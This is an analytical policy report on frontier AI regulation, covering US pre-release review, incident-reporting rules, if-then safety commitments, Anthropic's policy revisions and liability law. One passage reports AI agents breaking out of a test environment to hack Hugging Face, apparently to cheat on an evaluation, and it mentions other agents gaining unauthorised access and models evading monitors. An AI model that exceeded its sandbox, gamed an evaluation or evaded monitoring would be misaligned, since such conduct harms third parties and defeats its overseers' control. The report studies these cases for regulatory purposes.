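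The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

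Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit system anyway without a statute behind it.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the general public might not get the model until some time after they end. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has only ordinary hacking ability would not reach the threshold. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so if officials took 60 days, the developer could not use the order to make them stop.

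The framework that fills in these terms is not public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the threshold for coverage is classified too. The framework was still unpublished more than two months later (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings, whose accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a 30-day review during which the company limits its own employees' access to the model and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and developers apparently have to ask whether they are covered.

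The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This fits the administration's support for open development, but it removes early access where it would be most useful. Nobody can recall published weights, so the weeks before release are the last chance to act.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage produces more relevant results, but it also makes waiting for them more expensive.

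### How voluntary is it?

The clearest case of government review came before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Mythos and Fable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it did so at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

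The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes this administration, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the export controls influenced OpenAI. Still, the think tank's account identifies a real difference between the order's text and what happened in practice. The order allows a model's release unless somebody finds a lawful way to stop it, but OpenAI acted as if it needed officials to agree first. Although the wait was short, at 12 days, no published rule limited it, specified what evidence would end it, or gave OpenAI a way to appeal. A statute with a waiting period would at least have limited the wait.

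The programme may be growing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the testing, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

Incident reports are now the most common kind of notice in frontier AI law, and the time limits vary widely.

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report |
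|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

A short deadline gives earlier warning, but the developer may not yet understand what happened. California deals with this by letting the developer amend its report later. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but the 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police.

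California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. A drafter could instead start the period when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A system is a product built on a model (the trained network), such as a chatbot with its interface and filters, and often a different company runs it.

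If thieves copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, the theft probably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because no system has malfunctioned and nobody is hurt yet, although it may be the most important thing that happens to the model all year. If a medical product built on the model injures a patient, that is a serious incident, but the product's maker holds the records and the model's developer may never hear of it. The code of practice narrows the first gap only for companies that signed it, because its five-day limit covers the theft of weights.

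### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a serious incident at a leading developer fell outside California's notification duty. Hugging Face, a platform where people share open models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. The Institute for Law & AI explains that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

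KQED reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. That is probably right, with one possible exception. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among the reportable incidents. That exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

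If the reporting duty had applied, and if OpenAI had learned of its role on the day Hugging Face spoke publicly, a report five days later would have met California's deadline and just met the EU code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

By September the public had learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters had tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom responded that month by ordering state agencies to write new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024.

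### What California has received

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential portal for incident reports. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The page doesn't give the number of incident reports or summaries California has received, and as of early December 2026 neither number was public.

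This secrecy is lawful because the statute exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information for the legislature and the governor, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The attorney general and Cal OES may also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

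There are decent reasons to keep the reports confidential. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and a company that expects publicity will write as little as it can. But with perhaps half a dozen companies reporting, properly anonymising the summary may mean removing most of what a legislator would want to know.

### Information without protection

Critics of notification can fairly object that it does not by itself reduce risk. In the running example, the expected harm is the same after a bare notice, although the official who receives it knows more and may now share some of the blame.

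Defenders reply that notifying the government produces the evidence that later rules need. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make this case for SB 53, but accept that California must do more to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

Such evidence could be very valuable. Suppose officials think the true chance of danger is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Without knowing which, their best choice is to require the better test for every model, at an average cost of $263 million each. If they knew, they would allow free release at 0.1 per cent, at a cost of $20 million per model, and hold every model at 10 per cent, at a cost of $300 million. The average would fall to $160 million, saving about $103 million per model, which makes the cost of filing reports trivial by comparison.

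Chemicals regulation shows that requiring companies to notify the government may not produce new evidence about safety. About 25 years after the EPA began receiving notices about chemicals, only about 15 per cent of them included health or safety tests, because companies had to submit only the evidence they already had. To produce new evidence, the law must also require developers to run tests or put them at a disadvantage if they haven't.

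Incident reports provide some evidence without a planned study, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose none of the roughly 18 models above 10^25 operations that CSIS counted had caused a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, that record would only rule out a chance above about 17 per cent per model, so it would not help in choosing between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Near misses are far more frequent. A regulator could learn from harmless escapes, stolen credentials and models caught evading their monitors, provided that companies also reported how many tests they ran and how much they used each model. The regulator would need those totals because ten escapes in a hundred trials call for different rules than ten in a million.

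California's current definition excludes most of these events. By KQED's reading of the law, the attack on Hugging Face will not appear in the state's first annual summary unless OpenAI chose to report it.

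## Making safeguards conditional on capabilities

An official who receives a notice still has to decide how to respond. An if-then commitment specifies in advance which safeguards a model needs if it turns out to have a dangerous capability.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the fullest account of how this would work. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A commitment of the kind he describes has four parts:

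- a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire
- a test of how close a model is to the threshold, with a safety margin
- the safeguards a model needs once it gets there
- a delay to release, or to further development, if the safeguards are missing

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment to add safeguards once models cross a capability threshold. Someone who expects models to cross it next year expects the safeguards then, while a sceptic expects to pay for little more than the tests.

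Making safeguards conditional on capabilities does not suit every risk. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky looks for threats that could cause tens of billions of dollars in damage and whose safeguards take a long time to prepare. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks can improve their defences after the first incidents. An engineered pandemic is a better one because the first incident could be catastrophic.

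### A commitment on biological weapons

The following draft adapts Karnofsky's main example, with invented numbers.

1. This commitment covers any model that, without safeguards, would give people with a science degree but no specialist training at least a 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a biological weapon that could cause over $10 billion in damage.
2. Before releasing a model, the company gives 100 such people a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. They attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest steps in making such a weapon. Another 100 people attempt the same tasks with only search engines and textbooks.
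3. The company treats the model as over the threshold unless the results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent of such people would succeed with its help.
4. The company may release a model that is over the threshold only as a service on its own computers, and only after an outside team has spent two months trying to get past the model's filters without finding a reliable way. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.
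5. Until both safeguards are in place, the company does not release the model or train a more capable one. If it cannot store the weights securely, it deletes them.
6. The company's safety officer, whom only the board can dismiss, decides whether the model is over the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Until the officer decides, the company does not release the model.

The ideal test would have volunteers try to make and release a real weapon, which nobody could allow. The laboratory trial in the draft is a safe substitute, but it is slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers instead asked their models questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers worse than a person without AI help would probably be a poor adviser to a weapon-maker, so an easy test can clear it. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier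 than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

Karnofsky wants developers to design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes them, he argues, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, because no better test is available to show otherwise.

The margin in the draft is the gap between 10 and 5 per cent. It allows for the possibility that real misusers are more determined than the volunteers, or that someone later finds better ways to prompt the model or connects it to better tools. A margin also delays more safe models. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of dangerous models that the test in the running example catches from 80 to 90 per cent, but doubles the share of safe models that it flags, from 10 to 20 per cent. Expected harm falls by $40 million per model and the cost of delay rises by $30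 million, of which users bear $20 million. The wider margin is therefore worth having, but its net benefit is only $10 million per model.

The safeguards are harder to specify than the threshold. Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get past that training with particular patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training altogether, so the draft rules out publishing the weights. The outside team's failure to find a jailbreak is the kind of evidence that Wasil and colleagues thought too weak.

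### Who has to show that a model is over the threshold

An if-then commitment lets a developer release a model freely if the model's capabilities are below a threshold, and requires the developer to show adequate safeguards if they are above it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who must show which side of the threshold a model is on.

Suppose nobody in the group with search engines and textbooks succeeds. If an authority had to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 10 per cent of people would succeed with the model's help, it would need at least 16 successes among the 100 volunteers. If the developer had to show with the same confidence that fewer than 10 per cent would succeed, it could have no more than four. With five to 15 successes, neither side could prove its case, and whoever bore the burden would lose. The margin makes the developer's task harder, because to show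 a rate below 5 per cent it could have at most one success.

If a drafter writes only "if a model has the capability", the rule leaves open who bears the burden of proof. A company will naturally read it as "if we have established that the model has the capability", which puts the burden on whoever suspects danger.

The company also has a financial reason not to find out. Under Anthropic's original policy, reaching a higher threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the justifications for the policy's 2026 rewrite. The safety officer in the draft would face the same pressure unless somebody outside the company checked the results.

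### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. By METR's count, twelve companies had published such policies by March 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the agreement after Seoul, so the count includes only ten of the original sixteen.

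Each company could choose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting them very high. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before the Seoul deadline, and all three policies included some form of promise to stop. Later revisions made each promise depend partly on what rivals do.

| Developer | Promise in 2024 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and release as needed to have the safeguards in place | Since February 2026, a firm promise to delay in only two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing |
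| OpenAI | Release only models that score "medium" risk or lower with safeguards, and stop developing any that score above "high" | Since April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first say so publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Since February 2025, whether the company follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

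Google DeepMind's promise was the loosest from the start. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that the company listed possible safeguards but didn't say which capabilities would require which safeguards, leaving that to be decided case by case. The promise also gave the company the option to "add other protections", so it never strictly had to stop.

### Anthropic's safeguards come due

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a log of its changes. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months, with a margin meant to hold even if the company scaled the model up sixfold. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and found, according to the update page of Anthropic (2026), that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model,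 and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic then dropped the fixed margin, because it could not predict capabilities well enough to say whether a model met it, and extended the interval to six months. Both changes made the policy less strict. But the log, reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also records a stricter requirement. From October 2024, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. This placed the burden of persuasion on the developer, at least within the company.

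The burden of proof affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it had not established that the model would. As a precaution, it released the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content and stronger protection for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

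Anthropic kept its promise on safeguards, but it changed the standard first. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect the model weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. The argument is reasonable, but when a company redefines a safeguard a week before needing it, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company revised the standard on the merits or because it could not meet the old one in time.

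The safeguards were ready when the model was, so the promise to pause was not tested. The promise seemed more likely to matter for a different threshold, the ability to automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

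### Making the pause depend on rivals

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

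In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
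- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

One careless competitor close behind Anthropic would be enough to keep both promises from taking effect. Uncertainty would too, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence about rivals, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Doubt about competitors is therefore a reason against any duty to delay, whereas under the 2024 version doubt about a model was a reason for safeguards.

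The company also decides when the threshold has been crossed, and has found the threshold hard to define. Under the July revision, it is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to do in response. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks.

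Version 3 calls for arguments instead of listing controls for future models, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. Westover (2026) criticises rules of this type in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He says nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies press them to approve. He also thinks such rules may slow development too late, because they take effect only when danger is close. Both objections also apply to Karnofsky's original design, although a list of controls at least lets an outsider check whether the company has them.

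### The November 2026 delay

Anthropic did delay a model, though not because of an if-then commitment. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment (making the model behave as intended) and better security for the weights than it then had. He said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Nor did he cite any capability threshold or either of the situations in which the company has promised to delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied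 by January.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will barely postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is only about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

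The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress built by people who want a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does. It also measures only one kind of benefit. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the public benefits whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's steps, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The wait is a voluntary experiment that Anthropic can end when it chooses, as it can the pretraining delay.

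### Did the commitments lead to a pause, or to law?

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started a dispute over what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

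They were answering *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined Anthropic and argued for the change. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression the company was binding itself.

His 2024 paper gives some support to each side. It suggests an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it, and warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. But it includes delay in its definition of an if-then commitment, and a reader who took that definition at face value could fairly conclude that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready.

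The two sides are closer than they sound on whether the commitments led to a pause. Karnofsky concedes that the political will to slow AI down for safety is much weaker than he hoped, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now look untenable. He adds that campaigns for an immediate pause have achieved no more. His critics reply that they were comparing if-then commitments with a much wider set of measures, such as liability for harm and limits on data centres, and that years of work on tests could have gone into persuading legislators directly.

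Karnofsky and his critics disagree more sharply about law. The critics say that no one has worked out how to write a capability test into a statute, and that legislators have preferred compute thresholds and duties that apply from the start. Karnofsky answers that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice contain significant elements of the if-then approach.

The form of the texts supports him. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and the safeguards they apply as a result. The EU code goes further, since its signatories agree to proceed only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. But the critics are right that neither text contains a regulator-chosen capability threshold that triggers mandatory safeguards. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He hoped for tested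 industry standards first, then regulation, perhaps within about two years. California legislated within about a year, before such standards existed, and let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

### When the law enforces a company's own framework

If a large frontier developer breaks the safety framework it published under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach.

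The attorney general therefore has to prove only that the developer broke its own rules, not that the model was dangerous. That could be simple if the company had adopted the draft commitment on biological weapons. The attorney general could point to test records in which two of the 100 volunteers succeeded, and to the model's release without a report from an outside team. If the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards where warranted", it would be hard to prove a violation. A developer therefore risks more penalties by writing a precise framework than by writing a vague one.

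The penalty is also small compared with the cost of keeping a promise. In the running example, a three-month hold costs the developer $100 million in lost profit. A developer that ignored its framework and released the model would keep that profit and risk a $1 million penalty, though it could lose more if a court counted many violations or customers left.

However, a developer would usually not need to break its framework, because it is allowed to change the framework instead. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not require the state's approval, or evidence that the new version is as protective as the old one. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 1 March and finds that it exceeds the threshold. The developer raises the threshold on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March, and publishes the change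 and its justification on 1 April. The attorney general could argue that the old version remained binding until the developer published the new one, but the statute does not clearly establish this. That argument would fail if the developer published the change on 2 March, before releasing the model.

The duty to justify a change still has some value. Employees, customers and journalists can compare the versions, and the statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Outsiders can learn a lot from Anthropic's careful log of its changes, although publicity did not prevent any of those changes.

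A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding text. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents, and it describes the public safety goals it now sets itself as "not hard commitments". The separation has an innocent explanation, since the company and the statute define catastrophic risk differently. But readers who want to know what California can enforce will need the compliance framework rather than the better-known policy.

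A ban on weakening frameworks would keep bad rules in place. Anthropic, for example, dropped a requirement to test every three months after finding that it pushed staff to test often instead of well. A ban would also encourage companies to promise as little as possible in the first version. A better rule would let a developer strengthen its framework at once, while a weaker version would take effect only 90 days after publication and would not cover any model whose training had already begun. The developer would also have to disclose whether any current model had crossed the old threshold. In the example, the company could raise its threshold on 2 March, but it would have to hold the new model until the safeguards required by the old version were ready.

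That rule would not stop a company from writing a weak framework. To prevent that, the law needs its own minimum, such as a short list of capabilities for which every large developer must set a threshold, run a test that meets a stated standard, and delay release if the safeguards are missing. A common minimum would also address Anthropic's reason for making its pause depend on rivals, because competitors under the same law would have to stop at the same point, though developers in other countries would not.

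The EU already has something like a minimum standard, although it is general. Signatories of its code of practice write and may revise their own frameworks, but the AI Act still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider that weakened its framework until it permitted a dangerous release could therefore breach the Act even while following the framework.

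## Setting a duty of care

A developer that writes a weak safety framework can follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. Under a duty of care, the developer must take reasonable precautions against harm to others, whatever it has promised. A court usually decides which precautions were reasonable, usually after the harm has happened.

### What an injured person has to prove

Part of this duty already exists in California law. A provision of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this provision in its analysis of SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

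Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack an electricity grid and do $2 billion of damage. The owner of a factory that burned down sues the developer and has to establish four things:

- duty: the developer owed ordinary care to people like the owner, who never used the model
- breach: the developer left out a precaution that a reasonably careful company would have taken
- causation: the precaution would have prevented the damage, and an attack of this kind was foreseeable
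- damage: the owner suffered a loss that the law compensates

A judge normally decides whether the duty existed. The owner bears the burden of persuasion on the other points and has to show that each is more likely true than not. The loss therefore stays by default with the person who suffered it.

A claim against a careless developer can fail on causation. If the developer left out a filter that stops nine in ten attacks of the kind that caused the harm, the claimant can show that it would probably have stopped this one. If the filter stops only four in ten, the claimant loses, even if it cost almost nothing and any careful developer would have installed it.

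Under strict liability, the owner does not have to prove breach. The developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, although in a product case the owner must still show that the product was defective. American courts widely adopted this rule for manufacturers in the 1960s, as Ball (2025) recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, to make companies bear the costs that their products imposed on others. It spares the owner an argument about how a careful AI company behaves, for which most of the evidence is in the developer's files. (EU product liability law goes further, since courts there must sometimes presume the defect.)

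### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction.

Suppose a $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of the $2 billion grid attack from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $40 million to $4 million. That $36 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. If the safeguard cost $50 million, leaving it out would not be negligent, and the factory owner would bear the loss. Courts seldom have such precise figures, and judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

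Industry custom does not settle what the duty of care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision, also by Hand, that tugboat owners had breached their duty by not carrying working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tugs lost. Likewise, a frontier developer cannot defend itself simply by showing that its rivals also lacked a safeguard.

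### When the developer cannot pay

The formula compares the cost of the safeguard with the harm to everyone, but the developer compares that cost with what it expects to pay in damages, which depends on how much it owns. A company with $500 million can pay no more than that, however large the harm.

| Developer and rule | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | Saving |
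|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, strict liability | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |
| Can pay in full, negligence | $40 million | 0 | $40 million |
| Can pay $500 million, strict liability | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Can pay $500 million, negligence | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |

The negligence rows assume that victims win if and only if the safeguard was missing. A developer that can pay in full will install the safeguard under either rule. One with $500 million will skip it under either rule, since it would spend $30 million to save only $9 million or $10 million. Under strict liability, a developer must have about $1.7 billion to lose before the safeguard pays for itself.

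A rich company may reach the same conclusion if it expects victims to fail in court. If victims could prove causation only one time in four, the company's saving under strict liability would also be $9 million. Liability therefore works best for harms that are small enough to compensate and easy to trace, and an engineered pandemic meets neither condition.

One reply is to require insurance. If every developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $40 million without the safeguard and $4 million with it, so even the poorer company would save $36 million in premiums by installing it. But insurers have no loss records for frontier models and might refuse to sell that much cover. With a $500 million policy, the safeguard would reduce the premium by only $9 million. The American nuclear industry also faces limited cover, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps its liability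 at the most insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could do. Ball writes that the expansion of liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to afford insurance by the 1980s, and sometimes unable to get it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed punitive damages in 2024 as another answer. Courts would impose them after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the developer can still pay. In the example, strict liability leaves out $27 million of the safeguard's $36 million value. Suppose the safeguard also cuts the chance of a minor grid failure from 20 to 2 per cent. An extra $150 million in damages for each minor failure would restore the missing $27 million. This works only if minor failures come first and courts can recognise them as warnings.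 Existing law is also much narrower. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so an ordinary lapse in care would not qualify.

The remaining option is to require the safeguard before release. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that such rules work better than liability when companies cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do. All three conditions apply to catastrophic risks from frontier models, which is a reason to use both methods.

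### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to the largest and most expensive models, and combined a duty of care with enforcement before harm occurred. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers also had to be able to shut their models down.

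The bill's central wording changed twice. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have exempted a developer from some duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Legislators softened this standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability. At that stage, Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) described the bill as making developers demonstrate safety or accept additional requirements. The final version required "reasonable care".

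Reasonable assurance concerns the model, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. The developer at the start of this report, whose evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that its model is over the legal limit, could hardly give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. But it could still show reasonable care if it had run the tests and added the safeguards that a careful company would.

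However, the final bill kept one rule about the model itself. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This rule might have barred release even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution, although the attorney general would probably have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable.

The burden of production fell largely on the developer. It had to test the model before release, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, hire an auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

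- the quality of its safety protocol, and how faithfully it followed that protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. The last partly addresses the deliberate ignorance that Wagner described, because a developer that avoided testing would have weakened its own defence.

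Even before anyone was hurt, the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply. Financial penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model with $200 million of compute, a first penalty would be at most $20 million, less than the $30 million safeguard. The court order, and damages on top of the penalty, were the stronger deterrents.

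### The dispute and the veto

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier. Supporters could also argue that the duty was not new, since negligence law already requires ordinary care. Ball, who opposed relying on liability in this way, agrees that some form of liability almost certainly already applies to frontier developers.

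The bill did add to existing law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) write in *The State of State AI Law* that the bill's new statutory liability could have created significant extra legal risk for AI companies. The attorney general did not have to wait for a victim to sue, and the duty extended to copies of the model that other people had modified. The extension to modified copies mattered most to developers who publish their weights. Ball expects that any liability regime would in practice be strict for these developers, because they can always do less to prevent misuse than a company that keeps its model on its own computers.

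The text gave such developers some protection. It excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere and harms from combined software to which the model had not materially contributed, and it required only reasonable care. But a court could still have decided that publishing the weights was unreasonable, and developers could not have known in advance whether it would.

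Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

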